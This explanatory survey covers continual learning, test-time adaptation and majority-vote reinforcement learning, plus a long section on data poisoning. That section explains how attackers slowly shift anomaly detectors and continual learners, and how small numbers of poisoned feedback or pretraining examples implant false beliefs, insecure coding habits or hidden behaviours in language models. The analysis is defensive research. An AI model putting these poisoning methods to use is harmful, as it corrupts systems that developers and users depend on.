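The filter was essential. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best at the 10% budget, forgetting rose to 3.47 points, well above ordinary replay. The abstract cites this as evidence that the on-policy distribution is what reduces forgetting. But both sets of answers were on-policy and differed only in their scores, so the comparison measures the effect of the filter.

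A version that ranks responses by the model's own confidence, without using correct answers, did almost as well overall, with a final accuracy of 65.1%. But on one arithmetic task it scored 59.6, compared with 67.7 for the version with a scoring rule, because fluent wrong answers passed the confidence filter.

### Measuring change on the old tasks

CRAFT, a method by Hossen and colleagues, uses old prompts to determine which tasks may affect each other. Similar tasks share a set of edits to the model's activations, and each task also has a few edits of its own.

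When a new task arrives, CRAFT trains on it briefly and measures how the result would change the outputs on stored prompts from earlier tasks. The task joins the group with the smallest relative change, or starts a new group if every change is too large. Training then includes a KL penalty towards the group's current state. Finally, CRAFT merges only part of the new shared edits into the old ones:

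share kept = h / (h + final KL divergence)

With h = 0.6, the value chosen in the paper, CRAFT keeps half of the change if training ended 0.6 nats from the anchor and a quarter if it ended 1.8 nats away. The update becomes more conservative as the model drifts further.

Tasks in different groups cannot overwrite each other's edits, so if the system selects the right edits for each task, forgetting can arise only within a group. Among tasks that later shared their edits with a new task, average forgetting was 1.85 points with the full method. It rose to 21.55 points without the KL penalty, and to 13.74 when the penalty was kept but the new edits completely replaced the old ones. Limiting movement during training was therefore not enough, and the method also had to limit how much of the result it kept.

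On TRACE with Llama-3.2-1B, CRAFT lost 2.4 points to forgetting and reached a final score of 39.5. TreeLoRA, the best earlier method in the comparison, lost 7.4 points and scored 36.1. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CRAFT still lost less to forgetting, but its lead in the final score was only 0.17 points, within the variation between runs.

Hossen and colleagues also tested whether divergence on the old task's prompts predicts damage better than divergence on the new task's prompts, as Pinsker's inequality suggests. They forced pairs of tasks to share edits and measured how much the second task harmed the first. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation with damage was 0.50 for divergence on the old task's prompts and −0.24 for divergence on the new task's prompts. On Llama-3.2-1B, neither measure predicted the damage reliably.

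## What happens when a model learns from its own guesses?

Training a model on its own guesses makes it more confident, whether the guesses are right or wrong. This can raise its accuracy a great deal, even when many of the guesses are wrong, but it can also lead the model to give the same answer to every input.

### Entropy minimisation

Tent, a 2021 method, made entropy minimisation the standard way to adapt an image classifier without labels. For each batch of incoming images, it takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the classifier's own predictions (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Adapt in the Wild*). It changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal signals within a regular range.

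A yes-or-no prediction shows what such a step does. Let z be the model's raw score for "yes", called the logit, and let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) be the resulting probability. The slope of the entropy with respect to p is −z, and the slope of p with respect to z is p × (1 − p). Multiplying the two and stepping downhill gives

new z = old z + a × z × p × (1 − p)

The added term has the same sign as z, so each step makes the model more confident in the answer it already favors. With a = 1, ten steps raise the probability of "yes" from 60% to 90%, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 whether or not "yes" is correct. The ordinary loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11 if "yes" is correct, but rises from 0.92 to 2.30 if it is wrong.

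Training on a pseudo-label means treating the model's 60% "yes" as the correct answer. The usual loss then adds a × (1 − p) to z, which is 0.4 in the first step, compared with 0.1 for entropy minimisation.

### Two routes to collapse

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, name two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the answers. The model can inflate all its logits, or it can give one answer for everything. Since Tent adjusts scales and shifts, a small classifier with one of each can show both:

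z = scale × x + shift

Suppose the shift is 0. Increasing the scale from 1 to 2 raises the model's certainty for x = 1 from 73% to 88% without changing any of its answers. A larger scale always lowers the entropy here, so the scale keeps growing and the model becomes overconfident while its accuracy stays the same.

To see the other route, suppose half the inputs have x = 1 and should get "yes", and the other half have x = −1 and should get "no". The scale is 1, and a new camera adds 0.5 to every logit, so the logits become 1.5 and −0.5 and all the answers are still right. But entropy minimisation pushes the "yes" group up by 0.22 and the "no" group down by only 0.12, so the shared shift rises. After seven steps with a = 1, every logit is positive and the model answers "yes" to everything.

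The same rule repairs the damage if the two groups start further apart. With x = 3 and x = −3, the camera shifts the logits to 3.5 and −2.5. The "no" group now pushes harder (0.18 against 0.10), so the shift falls back towards zero. The push is strongest at a certainty of about 82%, so the group closer to that point determines which way the shift moves.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found both outcomes in real classifiers. They trained one model to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from others. They also adapted a model trained on ordinary photographs to artificially fogged ones. The table shows how often each model predicted its favoured class:

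| Images | Class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation nearly removed the bias for hospital 4, but for hospital 5 the adapted model no longer found any tumours. Nielen and colleagues conclude that collapse happens when entropy minimisation amplifies a bias that the change in the images has already caused.

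One remedy divides each image's loss by how often the model has recently predicted that image's class. If the model predicts two classes 85% and 15% of the time, an image in the common class gets a weight of 0.59 and one in the rare class gets 3.33. Across four medical data sets, this raised the average accuracy of one type of network by 4.2 points over the unadapted model, compared with 0.8 for Tent. The method needs a good estimate of these frequencies, which is hard to get when images arrive sorted by class. On sorted images, one network reached 56.2% with a slowly changing estimate and only 42.2% with a faster one.

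### Filters, flat minima and penalties

Niu and colleagues noticed that gradients grew sharply just before a model collapsed and then fell to almost nothing. They rejected gradient clipping, the obvious way to cap this growth, because typical gradient lengths vary so much between models and kinds of image that no single threshold would suit them all. Their method, SAR, instead filters images by the entropy of the model's predictions. With 1,000 classes, it skips any image whose prediction has an entropy above 2.76, about that of an even split between 16 classes. In one test, about a quarter of the images led to an update.

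A filter of this kind removes uncertain guesses but lets confident mistakes through. To make the model less sensitive to those, SAR looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. At each step it does the following:

1. It moves the adjustable weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises the entropy fastest.
2. It computes the gradient at that worse point.
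3. It returns to the original weights and applies the gradient there.

The 2025 extension, SAR², also monitors the model's internal representation by keeping a running average of the features for each predicted class. It penalises both redundant features and a bias towards some classes. To detect the bias, it feeds the average of all the class averages to the classifier, which should be maximally uncertain about such a mixture. This roughly doubles the running time.

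EATA combines a filter with a penalty on changing weights that matter for the original task, much like elastic weight consolidation. COME replaces the entropy objective with a more conservative one that sets aside some probability for "don't know", so weak evidence produces a smaller push towards certainty.

### An asymmetric update

ZeroSiam changes the structure of the update instead of choosing which images to use. It sends each image through the network once and produces two predictions from the resulting features. The target prediction comes straight from the classifier. For the online prediction, the features first pass through a small extra layer that initially changes nothing. The loss is

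entropy of online prediction + divergence between online and target predictions

where the divergence is the KL divergence added up in both directions. When computing the gradient, the method treats the target as fixed. The extra layer can learn a shortcut quickly, but doing so separates the two predictions and raises the penalty.

In the yes-or-no case, if the target stays at 60%, the loss is lowest at an online probability of about 69%, whereas minimizing entropy alone would push it towards 100%. In a real network the target also moves, because both predictions share the earlier layers. Chen and colleagues prove that the system settles short of collapse, but only under assumptions about how the network behaves.

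The comparison used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise, blur and fog. The figures are average accuracies over five models at the highest severity. For the last column, each model adapted only on images it had originally misclassified and was then tested on all the images.

| Method | Images sorted by class | Mixed corruptions | Adapted only on misclassified images |
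|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 30.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| SAR | 38.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| EATA | 40.7% | 42.9% | 33.5% |
| COME | 42.5% | 34.4% | 33.6% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.9% | 44.2% | 52.0% |

In the last column, ZeroSiam gained 23 points even though every original guess in that test was wrong. A wrong guess evidently doesn't always cause a harmful update, perhaps because each update changes settings that all the images share.

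Rankings of methods across papers are less certain. On mixed corruptions, SAR² scored 43.3% with one network and 61.2% with another in its own paper, compared with 40.4% and 57.1% for ZeroSiam with the same types of network. But results depend on who runs the method. Tent scored 13.4% on mixed corruptions in experiments by Chen and colleagues and 32.1% in those by Nielen and colleagues, though both used a ResNet50 with the same kind of normalisation.

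Entropy minimisation has had smaller effects on language models so far. ZeroSiam raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.6% to 28.6%, and Tent raised it to 25.4%. Much of ZeroSiam's gain came from a 30-problem exam, where the model went from one correct answer to four.

### Resets

SAR also restores the original weights if a running average of the entropy becomes abnormally low, since a collapsed model makes nearly all its predictions with very high confidence. This reset occurred only three times in all of SAR's experiments.

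RDumb, a method from 2023, resets the model at regular intervals, which limits how long errors can build up and doesn't require detecting them. In the camera example, the classifier gave wrong answers after seven steps, so a reset every five steps would have prevented the collapse. Each reset also discards anything useful the model had learned.

Resets matter when judging more complex methods. Niu and colleagues tested SAR and SAR² on a ResNet50, once starting afresh for each kind of corruption and once adapting continuously through all 15:

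| Method | Fresh start for each corruption | Continuous adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 37.2% | 27.4% |
| SAR² | 51.7% | 49.3% |

Without resets, SAR did worse than the unadapted model, which scored 30.6%. SAR² beat SAR by 21.9 points in this continuous test, but by only 14.5 points with resets. About a third of its advantage therefore came from avoiding damage that a reset would also have removed. A complex method that does well on a long stream should also be compared with a simple method that resets.

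The extreme case is to reset the model after every input, as MEMO does for images. MEMO never collapses, but it can't carry anything it learns from one image to the next. On a vision transformer, it reached 39.1% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for SAR². It also took about 500 times as long as Tent because it processes dozens of altered copies of each image.

Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, apply the same schedule to language models. Before answering a prompt, their model takes a few gradient steps that make the prompt's own words more probable. It then answers and discards the changes. To first order, a step of size a changes the log-probability of the correct answer by

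a × (prompt gradient · answer gradient)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The step helps if the two gradients point broadly the same way and hurts if they point in opposite ways. With so few steps, a step size suited to ordinary fine-tuning would hardly change anything, while a large one can ruin the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the step size for each layer and each step. That network needs correct answers during its training, though not afterwards.

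### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, has a language model generate many answers to each problem and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.3% to 57.6% with TTRL.

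Lin and colleagues also tracked each problem. They called a problem degraded if at least 50% of the model's answers to it were correct at first and that share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They called it learned if the share of correct answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned.

An average can hide such losses. If 20 of 100 problems fall from 60% correct to 20%, and 50 others rise from 75% to 95%, the average rises 2 points. Most of the gains Lin and colleagues saw came from the model becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve.

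The losses were concentrated in weaker models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems, Qwen2.5-7B on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%.

Llama's reported improvement on MATH-500, from 43.9% to 52.1%, should be treated with caution because it doesn't fit the problem-by-problem figures. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, and accuracy on another 36.4% of problems ended below 50%, so the final model can't have scored more than about 45%. The reported 52.1% may come from an earlier checkpoint.

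The reported share of learned problems is also probably too low. Lin and colleagues averaged the first three checkpoints to get a problem's starting accuracy, so a fast early gain counts as existing ability. By their count, Qwen3-4B reliably solved 74.4% of the MATH-500 problems from the start, with at least 70% of its answers to each one correct. Those problems alone would give an overall score of at least 52.1%. The original model scored 52.9%, so it would have had to get nearly all the other problems wrong.

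### Scaling down and skipping updates

On problems that later degraded, the correct answer often won the vote early in training and then almost disappeared. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate as a warning signal. This is the share of recent steps in which a problem's most common answer changed, and computing it doesn't require the correct answers. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of answers were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after it had collapsed. But a falling flip rate alone doesn't show that something is wrong, because it also falls when a model settles on the right answer.

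Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes:

- It multiplies the reward by 1 − 0.5 × flip rate, and by a further 0.7 if the leading answer has over 60% of the votes but has recently been unstable. If the answer changed in two of the last five steps and now has 70% of the votes, the reward falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
- While the vote is unstable, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least 8 of the 32 votes, so that a correct minority doesn't vanish.
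- Once a contested problem has settled on one answer, it skips the problem's updates 70% of the time, up to a quarter of the problems in each step.

The share of MATH-500 problems that lost accuracy, including milder losses, fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Average scores improved by less, from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. Skipping updates also reduces computation, and Qwen2.5-7B trained 29% faster with the full method.

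The share of newly learned problems stayed at or below 1% for both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B on this benchmark, so the method mainly protects what a model can already do. It also gives a model little to learn from when the model almost never finds the right answer, and the method's settings may need retuning for each data set.

### Why wrong votes can still train well

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why majority voting often works despite its errors. A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and applies the total to shared weights. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels can do harm if their errors add up.

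This is the difference between noise and bias again. Suppose every problem contributes 1 unit in the correct direction, and 20% of them also contribute an error of size 5. If the errors point in unrelated directions, 100 problems give a correct signal of 100 and a total error of about 22 (5 × √20). With 10,000 problems, the signal is 10,000 and the error is about 224. If all the errors point in the same direction, they total 100 in the smaller batch and 10,000 in the larger one, as large as the signal in both cases.

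Wilson and colleagues measured this by computing the updates that different rewards produced on the same answers. The table shows how well each update's direction matched that of an update based on correct labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The values are estimates for very large batches and can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

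| Source of the reward | Wrong rewards | Match with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels with errors that depend on answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels with errors that depend on answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Length of the answer alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

Errors that followed a rule were ruinous, but the same share of random errors was harmless. Errors from majority voting behaved like random ones, and the match with the correct update was close to 1 in all five models tested.

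The shared update can even correct wrong majority votes. In one early batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update based on those votes made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

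Training on correct labels still gave better results. On MATH-500, the majority answer out of 64 was right 74.7% of the time before training. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with voted labels and 84.5% with correct labels. The errors from successive steps also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, from a family known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

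Batch size and repetition could explain much of the difference between these results and the damage that Lin and colleagues found, but neither team varied both on the same model. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, using 256 problems per step from a pool of about 29,000. Lin and colleagues used 8 problems per step and went through the same small sets 30 to 60 times. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 problems per batch, and they warn that returning to the same problems could let errors accumulate.

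### What more votes can't fix

A larger vote removes only one kind of error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate sampling error, where the votes happen to miss the model's usual answer, from cases where the usual answer is itself wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of missing the usual answer is at most

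e^(−2 × m × (p − ½)²)

where m is the number of votes and p the chance that a single answer is right. If p is 60%, the majority is right about 88% of the time with 33 votes and 98% with 101. If p is 40%, those figures fall to 12% and 2%, so extra votes only make the wrong label more reliable.

Their method makes updates more conservative when the vote is split. It trains on pairs of answers, one that agrees with the majority and one that doesn't, and a split vote shifts the weight towards pairs that the model already ranks in that order. Suppose the model prefers the majority answer with a probability of 90% in one pair and 50% in another. The size of each pair's push is 1 minus that probability, or 0.1 and 0.5. If nearly all the votes agree, the weights are about 0.64 and 0.36 and the average push is 0.24. If only half agree, the weights become 0.76 and 0.24 and the push falls to 0.19. (This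 takes the method's base setting as 1.)

The method also stores the model's answers when they first become unanimous. If a later majority contradicts them, the method trains the model on the stored answers. Removing this safeguard lowered Llama's score on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. An early consensus can also be wrong, and the stored answers would then preserve the mistake.

Wang and colleagues compared four methods on five models and six benchmarks, reporting the final checkpoint because a user without correct answers can't tell when to stop. The number of runs that collapsed was:

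| Method | Collapsed runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| RENT, which rewards certainty | 11 |
| TTRL | 3 |
| Co-Reward, which rewards agreement across versions of a question | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 2 |

They report that their method equalled or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 settings, including two in which all four methods collapsed. Some runs did badly without counting as collapsed. TTRL lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one set of mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%, while the new method raised it to 45.3%.

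None of these safeguards can detect when a confident majority is wrong. That takes outside evidence, and Lin and colleagues point to recent methods that check answers with external tools, such as a program that recomputes the result. Suppose 20 of 32 answers agree on a wrong result and 8 give the right one. If a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and only answers that pass are counted, the right result wins by about 6 votes to 4. If the check passes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the wrong result still wins by about 8 to 5. If the model writes the checking program itself, the check may be no better than the vote, because the program can repeat the model's misreading of the problem.

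## Can limited updates stop someone who poisons the data slowly?

Limited updates slow a patient attacker, but they stop one only if honest data keep pulling the model back. Poisoning means deliberately placing false or crafted data in a learner's training stream. An attacker can use it to create a steady bias, which a cap on each update does not block. How far the model then moves depends on how long it remembers old data and how much of the new data the attacker controls.

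### A detector that learns what is normal

Kloft and Laskov (2010) answered this question for a simple security tool in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector represents each request to a web server as a point in space. It uses the average of past points as its centre and raises an alarm for any point more than a set distance from that centre. Because normal traffic changes, the detector keeps learning, and every point it accepts moves the centre a little.

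The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful request that now lies outside the radius. They can't alter the stored data, but they can send requests. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, since a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. The best attack is then to send a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the harmful request. The detector accepts it, the centre and edge move, and the attacker sends the next point at the new edge.

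If each new point has a weight of 1/n in the average, no accepted point can move the centre by more than 1/n of a radius. The update is therefore bounded, but the attacker can use the full allowance every time. With a fixed window of n points, the displacement after i hostile points, measured in radii, is

displacement = i / n

If the detector remembers everything, the weight of a new point shrinks as data accumulate. The first hostile point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1), the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on, which adds up to

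displacement ≤ ln(1 + i / n)

For n = 1,000, the attacker needs this many points:

| Displacement | Fixed window | All data remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,413 |

The second detector is safer because it stops adapting. Its limit applies to every point it accepts, legitimate or malicious, so if normal traffic moved by three radii, the detector would also need at least 19,086 requests to follow. Kloft and Laskov likewise object that remembering everything defeats the purpose of learning online.

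A detector with a fixed window has to drop an old point for each new one, and none of the rules studied for choosing that point was safe. Dropping the oldest point or a random one gives the same linear growth. Dropping the new point's nearest neighbour preserves the variety of the stored data, but in simulations the growth was still linear, and with many dimensions it was faster than under the simplest rule. On real web traffic, with 250 stored requests, an attacker who supplied all the new data had to replace at most 35% of the stored requests to get any one of 20 attacks accepted.

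### When honest data push back

An attacker rarely controls all the data. Suppose they control a share v, and the centre is already D radii from where it should be. A hostile point pushes it a further 1/n, while an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two balance when

v = (1 − v) × D

so the expected displacement levels off at

D = v / (1 − v)

For v = 5%, the centre can move at most about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. A larger window slows this movement but doesn't lower the limit. With a window of n = 1,000, the centre moves 90% of the way to the limit after about 2,400 requests.

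The formula is a special case of the earlier formula, e × b / (1 − k), for a model that influences its own data. Hostile points always lie one radius beyond the current centre, so they move with it. Therefore b equals 1, and e and k both equal v.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Honest requests must come independently from a fixed distribution around the starting centre, all within the original radius, and the detector must keep accepting all of them after its centre has moved. A real detector would begin to reject some, and each rejection weakens the pull that holds the attacker back.

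Kloft and Laskov's main theorem drops that last assumption and adds a safeguard. If more than a share α of honest requests set off the alarm, the operator restores a safe version and switches learning off. With honest data spread symmetrically around the centre, the expected displacement is then at most

(v + α × (1 − v)) / ((1 − v) × (1 − α))

which is 0.058 for v = 5% and α = 0.5%. The fixed distribution is harder to give up, because changing traffic is the reason to learn online in the first place. A real change would also cause false alarms, and the safeguard would then switch learning off just when the detector needed it.

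They tested the theory on 2,950 normal requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types. They had made the attacks resemble normal requests in other respects, so the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary and a small displacement was enough. According to the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. They also simulated the poisoning for one type with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. They did not test the calculated thresholds for the other 19 types by simulation.

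Sending a tenth of a popular site's traffic would be expensive, but on a quiet site one machine might manage it. The operator doesn't choose v, so Kloft and Laskov recommend monitoring false alarms as well. A detector could hold back a day's data and check the false alarm rate before learning from it.

### A hostile shift can look like a real one

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn a series of tasks and penalise distance from the previous model, so the anchor moves after every task. They classify attacks in three ways:

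- A frequent attack poisons a fixed proportion of the tasks. An infrequent one poisons a fixed number, however many tasks follow.
- An unbounded attack may use perturbations whose mean square grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. In a bounded attack it grows more slowly.
- A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds perturbations that average out to zero.

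The last distinction is the one between bias and noise, except that the attacker now designs the noise. Hu and Duan's results are:

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Non-shifted | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with their detection method |
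| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with their penalty |

The proof for the first row uses a single parameter. In this case, penalised training with a moving anchor is the running estimate, and the penalty sets the step size. If the steps shrink too fast, the estimate never loses its starting error, even without an attack. Otherwise, an attacker who adds the same amount Δ to every task makes the estimate settle Δ too high, so no choice of penalty avoids both outcomes.

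As with the faulty thermometer and the change detector, the data look the same whether the true value is higher by Δ or the attacker has added Δ. Because the proof assumes the attacker poisons every task, no method that sees only these data could do better. The proof is less informative when the attacker controls only a minority of the tasks. A running estimate would then eventually be off by that share of Δ, but a rule that compares tasks, such as taking a median, might do better.

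For the second row, a plain average of all the tasks is the best a learner can do against independent noise, but even that fails when the variance grows as fast as the number of tasks. If the attacker uses a variance of 100 over 100 tasks, or 10,000 over 10,000, the average still has a variance of 1.

### Catching rare attacks

A sudden, large change in a model may come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that corrects earlier damage. Hu and Duan's detection method, task-to-task verification, therefore combines the last two updates so that the model's earlier position cancels out.

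With one parameter, the score is the gap between the values in the last two tasks. Suppose the estimate is 10 and the step size is 0.1. A poisoned task with a value of 110 moves the estimate to 20, and two honest tasks with a value of 10 then move it to 19 and 18.1. The score is 100 for the poisoned task, 100 for the first honest task and 0 for the second, although the estimate is still moving. When a score is far above the recent average, the method discards the last two updates, because the score doesn't identify which task was poisoned. It therefore sometimes discards honest data.

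For linear regression, Hu and Duan prove a bound on the expected squared error that is proportional to K²/T after T tasks, K of them poisoned. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples the bound, while having ten times as many tasks in total cuts it to a tenth. The theorem assumes that all the tasks share one correct answer and that the attacker changes only the labels. The learner's penalty also grows with every task, which makes its step size roughly 1/t at the tth task, so it gradually stops adapting, like the detector that remembers everything.

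The guarantee depends less on catching attacks than one might expect. In the one-parameter case, with noise of standard deviation 1, 100 tasks and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the theorem's threshold is about 63. Quite large attacks can therefore go undetected, but the error still shrinks because a few attacks have little effect on an average over many tasks. A lower threshold is possible if extreme noise is very rare.

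Slow poisoning evades the score. If an attacker makes each task's value 0.1 higher than the last, then apart from noise, the score never exceeds 0.1, but after 100 tasks the data are 10 too high. This is a frequent, shifted attack, so it falls in the first row of the table.

### Spreading out the damage from noise

An attacker limited to bounded noise will put it where it affects the model most. With a standard penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation, noise of variance M in each of T tasks adds a squared error of roughly M / (T × g), where g measures how much information each task carries about one direction in the weights. For M = 10 and T = 100, the added error is 0.1 in a direction with g = 1 and 10 in a direction with g = 0.01.

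Hu and Duan's second defence strengthens the penalty in the most exposed directions until the attacker gains nothing by preferring one to another. They prove that this speeds up learning under attack, but only in the special case where the set of exposed directions stays the same.

They tested both defences on images split into 100 tasks of 500 images each. In the first test, the attacker poisoned ten tasks. The detection method caught all ten, both with a linear classifier on fixed image features and with a small network trained from scratch. With the linear classifier, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without an attack, so a developer who tracked only test accuracy could have missed the attack. But the poison in this case was far from subtle, adding 10 to each of the 768 features.

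In the second test, the attacker added noise to every task. The stronger penalty kept accuracy higher than elastic weight consolidation did. iCaRL, a method that replays stored examples, did worst. It had done better than elastic weight consolidation against the ten poisoned tasks, and Hu and Duan attribute that result to its clean stored examples.

### Why a small share can be enough

The limit of v / (1 − v) depends on honest data that contradict the hostile data, but most of a language model's training data are about other subjects. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, July 2025) reported that users who can only write prompts and rate answers could implant false claims in a 7-billion-parameter model.

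Hostile examples made up 10% of the feedback. On questions with one true and one false option, the model had chosen the false one 5% of the time for invented facts and 34% for fake financial news. After the attack, those rates were 65% and 81%. With only a hundred hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem. The training objective already penalised distance from a reference model, but this kind of conservative update did not prevent the attack. The effect was much smaller with a second training method that had a similar safeguard.

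When the model answered in its own words, the false claims appeared only with far more poisoned data. They were in 16% of answers when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily and wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions.

Success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples and much less on their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that hostile examples all push the model the same way, while ordinary feedback pushes it in unrelated directions and so cancels little of their effect. For the web detector, the share that matters is the attacker's share of the data on one particular question, which could be 100%. This may be why false statements did less damage in the continued pretraining experiment by Churina and colleagues, where the rest of the text stated the correct version of the same facts.

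Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly the same. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. If the number is constant, the share of the data an attacker must poison is about 43 times smaller in the largest data set than in the smallest. A developer can't assume that adding data will dilute the poison.

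### Learning one bit at a time

A developer can also limit how much information each update takes from the data. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, do this after a model's main training. In its simplest form, the method repeats three steps:

1. It makes a random change to a small set of the model's parameters.
2. It compares the changed model with the best one so far, either on the whole training set or by asking users which they prefer.
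3. It keeps only the result of the comparison, which is one bit.

After b rounds, the data can lead to at most 2^b different models. In the version with user votes, the training algorithm never sees anyone's text, so a hostile user can vote for one of the proposed models but can't supply training examples.

Hostile votes matter only when a comparison is close. If 6,000 of 10,000 voters prefer one model, an attacker has to switch 1,000 votes to force a tie. Labiad and colleagues assume independent votes and let the attacker change up to m of the s votes in each round. Their theorem puts the chance that this changes the final model at no more than

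b × (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

The proof contains a mistake, and the bound should be twice as large. The proof relies on the claim that no exact vote count has a probability above 1/√(2πs). For two voters (s = 2) that limit is 0.28, but two voters who choose at random split evenly with probability 0.5.

Even as printed, the bound is uninformative for the team's own experiments. With 150 rounds, 7,473 training problems and one altered result per round, it comes to 2.1, but a probability cannot exceed 1. With 100 million votes per round, the corrected bound is 3.6% for one hostile vote and passes 100% at 42 hostile votes. Quadrupling the number of voters would double the number of hostile votes needed to reach 100%, but halve their share of the total. The web detector's limit, by contrast, depends only on the attacker's share.

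A bound above 100% doesn't mean an attack would succeed, since the calculation assumes voters are evenly divided on every comparison. The experiments don't show whether one would, because they measured accuracy and resistance to privacy attacks but not to poisoning.

The method also learns slowly. In one comparison on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 0.2 points after 150 rounds and 3.9 after 1,200, compared with 7.9 after five passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Each round required a full pass through the training problems, which took about 30 seconds on 16 GPUs.

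## How much new learning do these limits give up in practice?

The loss of new learning ranges from almost none to serious. In one forecasting experiment, a model that skipped nearly half its updates kept about 99% of the benefit of learning. In an image classifier, a strong penalty on weight changes left the network poor at learning anything new. The loss depends on which part of the model a limit holds fixed and how tightly it does so.

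### Penalties that freeze a network

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image classifier on 20 tasks, one after another, each with five new kinds of object. They measured new learning by forward accuracy, which is the best accuracy the classifier reached on each task while training on it, averaged over the tasks.

They also tracked how the network represented a fixed set of images from the first task. A representation is the list of signals that a layer produces for an image. Their measure of change is

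1 − average cosine similarity to the representation after the first task

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a representation moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the similarity is 0.71 and the change, measured as one minus the similarity, is 0.29. Such a change isn't necessarily harmful, because later layers can adjust to it and still give the right answer.

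Si and Qin trained ten networks with each of four methods:

- Plain training learned each new task but soon forgot the earlier ones.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept the representations almost unchanged, but the networks learned later tasks poorly.
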